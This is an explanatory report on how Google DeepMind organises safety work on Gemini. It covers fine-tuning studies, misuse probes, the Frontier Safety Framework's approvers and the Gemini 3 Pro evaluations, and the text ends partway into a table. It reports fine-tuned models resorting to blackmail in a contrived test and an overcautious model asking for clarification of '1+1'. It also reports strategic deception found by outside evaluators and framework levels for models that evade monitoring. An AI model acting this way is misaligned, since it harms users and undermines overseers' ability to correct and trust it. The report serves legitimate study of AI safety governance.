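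In 2022–23, Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. This share compares the laboratory with other employers in the region, and doesn't measure how Google DeepMind divides its own recruits between Europe and America. The share would fall if the London office hired as many people as before while its competitors hired many more. Nolan reported that Mistral AI, a French company, and Anthropic had gained most from the decline. Their growth may make posts in London harder to fill, but it isn't evidence that Google DeepMind moved those posts to California.

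## How safety work enters Gemini's training

Safety research affects Gemini's users only once someone builds it into the model or the software around it. This can happen during pretraining, when the model learns to predict a huge body of text, or during post-training, which shapes its behaviour. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning. After training, engineers can still add filters and monitors around the model without changing it.

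Turning a finding into a change to Gemini takes roughly four steps. A researcher notices a behaviour, tests a change that might correct it, and persuades the teams that build Gemini to adopt it. Those teams then add the change to post-training or the deployed system. Google hasn't published a formal procedure, but its researchers' posts, its job adverts and Shah's 80,000 Hours interview include a good deal of information about who does each part of this work, though less about where they do it.

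### Gemini Safety and ASAT

In *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, an advert for a post in Zurich, Google DeepMind called its Gemini Safety team "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of its latest Gemini models. A 2026 advert with the same title listed the job in Mountain View.

ASAT develops methods and helps other teams apply them, but it doesn't run Gemini's training. In Google DeepMind's 2025 hiring round, only Gemini Safety offered jobs in Zurich, so some of the people who work most closely on Gemini may be based outside London and California.

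The interests of Gemini Safety and ASAT are converging. In June 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a senior researcher to join Gemini Safety, turn ASAT's alignment research into practical training, and "own the path from research to production" (*Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, 2026). The company explained that filtering a model's output or teaching it to refuse requests had suited single exchanges, but wasn't enough for AI agents that plan and act over long periods. Applicants could choose Mountain View or London.

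ASAT no longer avoids working on Gemini's current priorities, and its Deep Alignment group looks for projects that are likely to matter for future systems too. Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons for the change. The models that will greatly speed up AI research may be similar enough to today's that alignment methods carry over. Choices made now may also affect how later models turn out. And if progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini may drive that research, so those versions need to be aligned.

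Farquhar and Shah now expect a growing share of ASAT's effort to go into putting research into practice. They admit that ASAT's focus on future systems probably made it late to some opportunities with current ones. An earlier sign of this shift was Google DeepMind's recruitment for Applied Interpretability, a new ASAT subteam meant to make models safer in production.

### Finding a behaviour and testing a change

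Deep Alignment's published studies cover the first two steps of the route. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is part of ASAT, examines which stage of training gives Gemini its safety behaviour. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, but no reinforcement learning. They then compared these models with the public versions.

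The tests included alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. The team also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had other models grade the responses. The behaviour of the fine-tuned models and the public versions was "remarkably similar" across the tests. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that fine-tuning was a good place to intervene. They warned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

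The comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining, since all the models had been through both. It also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can make a model safer. A commenter on *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggested that Google's post-training team might just be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. Google DeepMind seems to want more from it, since its June advert for Gemini Safety preferred candidates with three years' experience of post-training with reinforcement learning, or the equivalent.

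Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published in June 2026, found that deleting examples of bad behaviour from fine-tuning data often failed to prevent that behaviour, and investigated why. It studied three traits of fine-tuned Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when a user kept telling them they were wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

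To find the cause, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that didn't show these traits. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same prompts several times, changing only the "teacher", the model that had written the answers. Flash still blackmailed and doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but largely did neither when trained on the answers from Olmo's own training data. Negative emotion depended much less on the teacher, so the three traits probably don't have a single cause.

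The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two competing answers mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role play. Using Olmo's answers for the date prompts removed the date confusion, and using them for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect, because something in the remaining answers produced the same behaviors, and the team doesn't know what. Blackmail became more common when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total.

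Trainers may therefore need to supply better answers instead of removing bad ones. This is more work for the Gemini teams, because someone first has to find or train a teacher that behaves well, and a new teacher may also change the student in other ways. But the experiment used a small set of Olmo's prompts, so it doesn't show that the same swap would work in Gemini's full training mixture.

In a third study, *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, a Google DeepMind team wrote a short list of positive traits, generated conversations in which an AI showed them, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on those conversations. The traits carried over to situations unlike the training conversations, including long exchanges with a user whose delusions escalated.

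But the training had side effects. When the researchers tried to teach the model to ask about vague requests, it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". The training conversations also contained no use of software tools, so the model sometimes became worse at using them. In one test, its poor tool use looked like a principled refusal to act. Mixing in Gemini's ordinary training examples helped a lot.

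No public source identifies the city where these experiments were run. London is a reasonable guess for at least some of them, since Shah said most of the attention to safety was there, and Google DeepMind put Deep Alignment first among ASAT's hiring priorities in its July 2026 London job advert.

### Persuading the Gemini teams

The side effects in that third study are a small version of the problem Shah described to Wiblin in December 2025. Google has to produce one set of model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and run it on one system. Those weights have to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements, so a change made to meet one can interfere with another.

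Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advised people outside AI companies to think of the companies as apathetic, although he believed his own did care. Google DeepMind's staff are too busy to work out why a proposal is good, so someone has to show them exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else.

Shah said he would consider using a set of training examples if it solved a real problem, improved one measure by a decent amount and left three other obvious measures unharmed. Anyone proposing a change should also know how much computing it needs and how much longer users will wait for an answer. Simple methods are easier to adopt than fancy ones, and methods that involve many teams are especially hard. Shah was advising outside researchers, but ASAT's own proposals have to fit into the same model.

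Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to the pretraining data so that models would be better at helping with safety research. Shah said the prevailing view was now closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from such writing how to act like a malicious AI or how to evade the safeguards its developers planned to use.

Anyone proposing a change in training has to satisfy the people responsible for whatever it might affect. Shah didn't name one person who must agree, and Google DeepMind employs programme managers to bring those responsible together. In an advert that closed in March 2026, *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, Google DeepMind sought someone to deliver the safety data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The manager would coordinate groups within Gemini, including those responsible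 for releases and model behaviour, and win their agreement "without relying on direct authority".

Dragan's role co-leading post-training probably made agreement easier, at least before Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini. Even so, Shah acknowledged in Google DeepMind's 2025 hiring notice that not everyone involved in decisions took AGI safety seriously, and that it was sometimes set aside for more urgent matters. When bureaucracy blocked something important, his team appealed to more senior people. He thought this caused delays but had little effect on the team's output, because researchers could work on other projects in the meantime. He had a reason to play the problem down, since he was trying to attract applicants.

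### Probes that detect misuse

Some safety work does not change the model's weights. Shah told Wiblin that filters outside the model are much easier to update, because engineers can aim them at particular prompts or problems. Google DeepMind also hires for this work. Its job listing *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* was for an engineer to build defences against severe misuse, including cyberattacks and help with weapons.

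One such defence is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a request. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe costs very little to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen design had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the requests, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. When they used the probe for the clear cases and sent the other 8% to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

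Product needs shape safety research before anyone proposes a change. Kramár and colleagues, for example, counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted the system almost never to flag innocent users. The system also had to handle prompts hundreds of thousands of words long. A simple probe missed 99% of the attacks buried in long stretches of code, while their chosen design missed 3%. That design missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21% of the same attacks.

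Google used these findings when it put probes into the public versions of Gemini. The interpretability team helped with the work. Shah and Farquhar called it a complex change because it affected many parts of the company's systems. They credited the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on such defences well before it needed them.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that a year or two earlier, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) because it didn't think its models were capable enough for serious misuse. By December 2025, it was trying to stop them and wanted outside research on the problem.

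### Whether this draws influence to California

As safety work comes to depend more on the people who build Gemini, the offices where they work may gain influence. A researcher in the same office hears about their plans sooner and can settle objections in person. London is usually eight hours ahead of California, so colleagues in the two places share little of the working day.

The best evidence for this argument is a June 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Manager, Safety, Alignment, and Collaboration, DeepMind* (2026). Google DeepMind offered the job only in Mountain View, supporting its vice-president of safety and alignment. The manager would run the organisation's annual and half-yearly planning, manage its budgets and staff numbers, and allocate resources to projects. Much of this planning therefore probably happens in Mountain View, although the vice-president may work elsewhere.

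On the other hand, Google DeepMind said in that advert that the safety team was spread over four cities, including London, and asked for experience working across time zones. London also has its own Gemini staff. Gemini Safety was willing to base its senior post-training researcher there, and Shah said in 2025 that the whole laboratory was split fairly evenly between London and the Bay Area. Researchers can easily send training examples and tests between offices. If fine-tuning determines most of Gemini's safety behaviour, someone in London can influence it by sending better examples to the people who run the training.

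This reply is more convincing about how safety work gets done than about how people decide which work goes into Gemini. Only a few safety changes can go in at a time, and the people who choose them will probably listen most to colleagues they know and trust. But no public source shows where most of Gemini's post-training leaders work, or describes a safety project that failed because its researchers were too far away. There is good evidence that ASAT now depends more on the Gemini teams, but much less that this has moved influence from London to California.

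## Who approves a model under the Frontier Safety Framework

When Google decides whether to release a trained Gemini model, it is supposed to follow the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) for the most severe dangers. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of the framework since May 2024. The second listed three councils that could approve the response to a dangerous model. Google DeepMind removed their names seven months later and has not named an approver in the framework since.

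### From a test to a decision

Google DeepMind's current rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), address four risk domains. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The fourth concerns models that greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control.

In each domain, researchers work out how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. This minimum is called a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches one of the AI research levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

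Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), because a model may improve before the next round of tests. A later version of the same model goes through the full assessment again only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it.

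If a model crosses an alert threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts estimate how close it is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL) and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring of users and protection against theft of the model's weights. If the model still seems far from the CCL and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

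In the last step, approval, staff assess the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, an argument others can check that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. In the fourth domain, Google also needs this approval for some internal uses, such as letting the model automate AI research, because a model that resists control could do damage even if it is never released.

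This procedure gives a lot of power to people who never formally approve anything. A model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as acceptable under the framework without a safety case, so the experts who interpret the tests largely determine how much scrutiny a model gets. The staff who judge whether an updated model has improved enough to need new tests have similar influence.

The approvers also have a lot of discretion, so it matters who they are. They may take into account that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less danger. They may accept weaker security than the framework recommends if they consider it adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

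### The four versions

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause its deployment or development, or add procedures such as more precise tests. The company promised a response plan in such cases, but the main text did not name an approver for it.

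Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) followed on 4 February 2025. It widened the biosecurity domain to cover all CBRN attacks, dropped autonomy as a separate domain, and recommended a security level for each misuse CCL. It added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. According to Shah and Farquhar, no other company had included misalignment in such a framework.

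The new section had two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. Google DeepMind proposed to address this with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the model could cause the same harm even with the monitor running. Google DeepMind had no remedy for that yet and said it was researching one.

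This was also the version that named approvers. Once a model reached an alert threshold, its response plan would go for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the laboratory's own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework.

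The words "such as" allowed for other bodies, and "and/or" meant that one council might be enough. Google DeepMind did not explain which council would handle which danger, or what would happen if two of them disagreed. The wording did make clear that two of the possible approvers belonged to the laboratory and the third to Google.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, replaced the named councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". It added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and required approval for large-scale internal use of models that had reached a machine learning research CCL. It also made the misalignment section "illustrative only", with no rules for deciding whether a misalignment risk was acceptable.

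Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover risks that are significant but not severe. One covers CBRN attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and has almost the same definition as the first misalignment level in Version 3.0. The rules on misalignment became stricter because a governance function now has to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that reaches this level or puts it to high-risk internal use, which Version 3.0 did not require. They also became looser, because the danger now ranks below a Critical Capability Level and staff don't have to write a safety case. The second misalignment level in Version 3.0, for models that can defeat monitoring, has no direct successor.

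Google DeepMind listed a description of its internal governance among the additions in Version 3.1. The description, one short paragraph, mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. It states that responsibilities are "clearly defined" throughout the organisation but doesn't identify who holds them.

| Version | Date | Main additions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
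| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | CCLs in four domains | None in the main text |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each misuse CCL; deceptive alignment | Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and/or the Google Trust & Compliance Council |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; approval for some large-scale internal use | "The appropriate governance function" |
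| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | TCLs; a short description of governance | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind also stopped mentioning a pause. In Version 2.0, it wrote that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold. In the two later versions, it relies on the rule that a dangerous model can't be released without approval, which has a similar effect on releases but doesn't stop further development.

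Google DeepMind has raised its security standard for misuse risks to include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it calls the standard a recommendation, and its approvers can settle for less. Some outside readers have taken the framework to be firmer than that. For example, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, says the company "commits to a higher security standard" for these risks.

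Shah defends this kind of caution. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that critics had called the first version weak because it never used the word "commit". In his view, it described more accurately what Google was going to do. He pointed out that Anthropic had made strong promises in its own policy and later softened many of them. His argument is a good reason not to promise particular safeguards years ahead, but it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed the councils' names, since a company can publish a new list when its committees change.

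### The councils and the launch forum

According to an April post by Google DeepMind (2025) about its plans for AGI, Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures. The council worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility.

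Google has published much less about the Trust & Compliance Council, whose name suggests that it serves the whole company. No public source gives the full membership of any of the three councils or the city where it meets.

It is also unclear how much the AGI Safety Council could decide. In February 2025 it was one of the bodies that might approve a response plan, but in April Google DeepMind described it as making recommendations. It may have done both. If its role was mainly advisory, Legg's position gave the laboratory's founders influence over these decisions but not final authority.

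Google has since described a different set of bodies. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while other forums and expert reviews cover the applications Google builds on those models. This is the clearest public statement of who approves a Gemini model, and it places the decision within Google DeepMind. Google didn't say who sits on the forum, who chairs it and from where, or whether it is the "governance function" in the Frontier Safety Framework.

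The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of Google senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. The council makes recommendations and has no part in approving individual models, so it gives people above Google DeepMind more influence without obviously taking a decision away from the laboratory.

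Lawyers also take part in the process, as Version 3.1 mentions legal and compliance reviews. When the laboratory published Version 2.0, Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, spoke for it in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). His double role fits those reviews, but speaking for the framework does not show that he approves models under it.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ranks above all these bodies. Wiblin asked Shah whether ASAT could veto a model that Pichai wanted to release. Shah answered that if his team recommended one thing and Pichai disagreed, Pichai's decision would prevail.

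Shah disliked the question because he thought it implied that the safety team and the company were enemies. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to decide well. That may be a healthier way to run a company, and a team that fought every launch would probably lose its access. But it works only as long as the decision-makers want that information. According to Shah, a Google executive has final authority over a Gemini release, whatever the Launch Review forum decides.

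### How the work spread across Google

Work on the framework has spread from ASAT to many teams across Google, but even at the start it needed support from outside DeepMind. In ASAT's February 2025 hiring notice, Shah wrote that quick approval from Hassabis and Legg would not have been enough to publish it. Google as a whole was publishing it, so his team had to consult people throughout the company.

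Shah offered this as evidence that Google took AGI safety seriously, since those people could have ignored the proposal. He added that the first version came out before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Google and other companies promised to publish such frameworks. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the companies announced their promises on 21 May, four days after Google DeepMind published the framework, and Google was probably already discussing them.

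His remark is better evidence of who had authority. In 2024 two of DeepMind's founders, including its chief executive, could not adopt a public safety policy for their own models without the rest of Google. This was a year after the merger, but the merger may not have taken that power from them. Google already controlled DeepMind's ethics review in 2021, and DeepMind had never published a comparable policy alone.

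Many teams now take part, and ASAT's role is largest in assessment. Shah told Wiblin that engineers on his team test for dangerous capabilities and write the safety reports that accompany new models. Shah and Farquhar say ASAT contributes less to the safeguards. Google's security teams help ASAT build the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company.

Shah and Farquhar also say they try to turn vague concepts into approximate numbers, so that colleagues can make decisions with little effort that used to require a specialist. For example, ASAT worked with Epoch, a research group, on a way to combine many benchmarks into one score for a model's overall ability, and uses the score to help choose which models to assess first. A measure like this can let other teams apply ASAT's judgement without consulting its members.

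### Gemini 3 Pro as an example

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two months after Version 3.0 of the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research, along with exploratory tests for misalignment. The company concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL) in any of these areas.

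The decision was closest in cybersecurity. Testers gave the model 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. It solved 11, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 by an easier route than the designers had intended, but experts who examined the attempts thought it could probably have managed the intended route and counted them as successes.

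This put the model above the alert threshold. The testers then gave it 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, in which the model has to break in, explore a network and break in again. It solved none of them from start to finish. Based on these preliminary results, the company's experts decided that the model was still below the CCL, and Google DeepMind kept its existing safeguards against cyber misuse in place as a precaution.

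To assess the risk of CBRN attacks, the testers used multiple-choice questions, open questions and red-teaming by specialists. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were mostly accurate but not novel or detailed enough to help a poorly resourced attacker much. In machine learning research, the model did better than its predecessors but remained well below the alert threshold.

The manipulation study involved 610 people in Britain. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Google DeepMind ethics committee staffed by outside academics approved the study. The committee is one of the few approving bodies the company named in the report.

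In the misalignment tests, outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that this could affect users in rare cases. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges.

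ASAT supplied the tests for stealth and situational awareness and much of the research behind a check on whether people could read the model's reasoning. Shah and Farquhar say partner teams developed the methods for the cyber and manipulation tests. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team compared the outside results with its own. The company mentions its experts in its account of the CBRN tests but does not name their team.

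Google also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from other outside groups, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These groups chose their own methods, and Google DeepMind used their findings to help decide whether the model had reached a CCL. But they tested a similar earlier version, and Google's staff decided what the findings meant for the model's release.

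Google DeepMind writes only that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment", without naming who made the decision. Judging by the *Progress Report*, the Launch Review forum probably gave the approval. The omission matters because the model had crossed an alert threshold. Under Version 2.0, the response plan would have gone to a body such as the three councils. By November, Version 3.0 applied, and outsiders could no longer tell who had to approve the plan. The model did not need a safety case because the experts had placed it below the CCL.

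### Criticism from outside

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, suspected Google DeepMind of leaving inconvenient information out of the Gemini 3 Pro report. Wiblin put several of Mowshowitz's objections to Shah, including that the company had relied on the newer cyber tests to clear the model but published little about them. The company did report that the model fully solved none of the 13 challenges, but it gave little information that would help a reader judge them. Shah said the tests were still changing and were already good enough to rule out the CCL.

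Another objection was that the threshold for calling a model dangerous seemed to rise as the models became more capable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, because the company had revised its framework to measure expected real-world harm more directly. Shah said his colleagues had learned more about which abilities were dangerous and had made their tests more rigorous, but he conceded that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts.

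He is probably right that the first thresholds were crude, and it would be odd to keep a bad test just for consistency. But the company that wants to release the model also rewrites the test, and outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether it does so in good faith. Shah doesn't think the reports should serve that purpose. He sees them mainly as a formal statement that the company has judged a model safe, and would rather have independent auditors examine the test questions and how staff graded the answers.

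He also has doubts about requiring these tests before every release. Companies want to launch quickly, so a test that holds up a launch has to be fast, which may lower the test's quality. Since capabilities have grown fairly smoothly, he thinks a recent test of an earlier model is enough if the threshold includes a safety margin. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which small changes in post-training can greatly alter.

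TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter from PauseAI UK, a campaign group, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises from the Seoul summit in how it documented Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model in March and taken more than a month to publish detailed information about its safety tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

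Google DeepMind replied that testing had taken place, which did not fully address the politicians' objection to how late the public had learned about the tests. The letter shows that the laboratory's London headquarters exposes it to pressure from Parliament. But the letter had no legal force, and there is no sign that it changed who approves a model. Google DeepMind removed the councils' names from the framework less than a month later, though nothing connects the two events.

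The American government is a newer source of pressure. Google is one of six companies covered by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so Google may have to choose its auditor before it knows exactly what the auditor will check.

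The auditors could matter more than the internal team. Google already has ASAT and Gemini Safety, and might be able to meet the first commitment by renaming an existing group. An auditor with enough access could find out who approved a model and whether they followed the framework. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro had no evident mandate to do this. No public source shows whether Google will create a new safety team for the accord, or whether such a team would work in London, California or elsewhere.

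## The AI responsibility team's move to global affairs

Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team, a group of about 90 people, helped assess what harm models could do before decisions about releasing them. In August 2026, Google announced in an internal email that the team would move from the laboratory to global affairs, the division that handles its public policy and lobbying.

This was at least the fourth time since 2022 that Google had moved staff who work on AI responsibility. In April 2024 it put some of them closer to the people who build its models, while the other moves gathered them in central departments.

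### The Responsible Innovation team

Google created a team called Responsible Innovation in 2018, after protests against Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon. The team checked projects against the AI Principles, a public code of ethics Google adopted that year.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives an example of what such a check could do. Reviewers found that Parti and Imagen, two models that turn written descriptions into pictures, could produce deepfakes, violence and harmful stereotypes when depicting people. Google therefore blocked the models from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, because other companies' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software was good at recognising the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed pictures of people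 as long as no face was photorealistic.

The reviewers clearly had influence in this case, but most of Google's teams didn't have to consult them, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity to make governance more centralised. The number of reviews more than doubled the next year, to over 500, most of them about putting generative AI into products. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) said the company was working to spread much of this activity across departments.

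In January 2024 Google split the team up. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and 90% of the staff went to Trust and Safety, which Digital Watch described as part of global affairs. Google said the move put the team at the centre of its trust and safety work, but employees didn't know how future reviews would work. The split may have been part of the plan from 2023, although that wouldn't explain why Google left the review procedure so unclear.

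Neither the 2022 move nor the 2024 split is known to have involved a change of city. Much of the work was already spread across many offices. In 2022, for example, Google had 423 trained volunteers in 98 international offices who advised colleagues on the principles and looked for problems in products.

### Closer to the models in April 2024

In the 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind, Pichai kept responsible AI research in Google Research. He reversed that decision a year later, writing in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

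He had a practical reason to do it then, because in the same memo he moved all the Google Research teams that focused on building models to Google DeepMind. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed in Google Research, they would have been in a different division from the teams building the models they were supposed to make safer.

Pichai added that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. He didn't name the teams, which probably included Responsible Innovation. He argued that the two changes would clarify who was accountable at each stage and improve the flow of information between models, products and users. Google therefore wanted some of its responsibility staff near the model builders and others in a central department that served all its products.

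Google had recently paused Gemini's image generation after the model produced inaccurate historical pictures (Reuters, *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push*). Pichai didn't mention the episode in his memo, though he promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming. The failure could support either half of his plan, since specialists working beside the developers might have noticed the fault early, and a stricter central check might have caught it before launch.

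### The transfer of 2026

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the new transfer after reviewing the internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), a 27 August item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), published by DIGITIMES the next day, reported that Google planned the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation. Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive earlier in August.

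The team runs the tests for CBRN risks, which the Frontier Safety Framework covers, so its results matter for a model's release. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users.

According to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, safety staff working on model behaviour, privacy and security were to remain at Google DeepMind, and the departing team would keep its access to the laboratory's computing resources. Daily News is an anonymous digest, so these details are less certain than the transfer itself. But they fit what is known about ASAT, since press coverage in mid-September still described Shah and Dragan as DeepMind researchers.

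If Daily News is right, Google has split its testing for severe harm between two organisations. ASAT, which supplied the tests of stealth and situational awareness for Gemini 3 Pro, is still in the laboratory, while the people who test whether models can help with weapons report to global affairs. Both kinds of test inform decisions under the same framework.

### What the staff objected to

Members of the team feared losing some of their independence and finding it harder to detect threats. They also expected less access to the work of Gemini's developers, which could keep them from asking the right research questions, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's report by the advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused.

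The move doesn't obviously make the team less independent. At Google DeepMind, the testers worked for the organisation whose models they were testing, and it was under pressure to release them. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates by August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune. Companies often put auditors outside the departments they audit for this reason, and Google could have made the same argument for moving the team.

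But global affairs staff try to persuade governments to adopt rules that suit Google, and a finding that Gemini helps people make chemical weapons would be useful to politicians who want stricter ones. A manager in that division therefore has a motive to prefer mild findings, or to control how colleagues describe bad ones. Google's lobbyists also need accurate tests, however, because giving a government a false assurance could seriously harm the company. There is no public evidence that anyone in global affairs has changed or held back a result. Moving the team to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, where Google put Responsible Innovation in 2022, would have separated the testers from the developers without putting them in the same division as lobbyists.

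The objection about access to Gemini's developers is stronger. Suppose the developers give a new model the ability to search chemistry databases and plan experiments. Testers who hear about this months before launch can design a test for it, but with a week's notice they may only have time to repeat the questions used for the previous model, and a good score on those would be little evidence about the new danger. Computing access doesn't solve this problem, because testers can use it to run experiments but still wouldn't know which ones they need.

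No public source gives Google's reason for refusing the requests or the number of people who asked, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. Managers may have wanted to keep the team whole, since global affairs would have received a weaker group if the most experienced testers had stayed behind. The requests do show that those staff took the danger seriously enough to try to leave their team.

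According to Daily News, the team's transfer also raised fears of resignations after several well-known researchers had left Google. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the laboratory's AI safety team, had already resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, Nolan reported.

### Google's reply and its reasons in 2024

Google denied that the reorganisation would affect its safety programmes. It said that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of models and products.

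| Date | Staff moved | Destination | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
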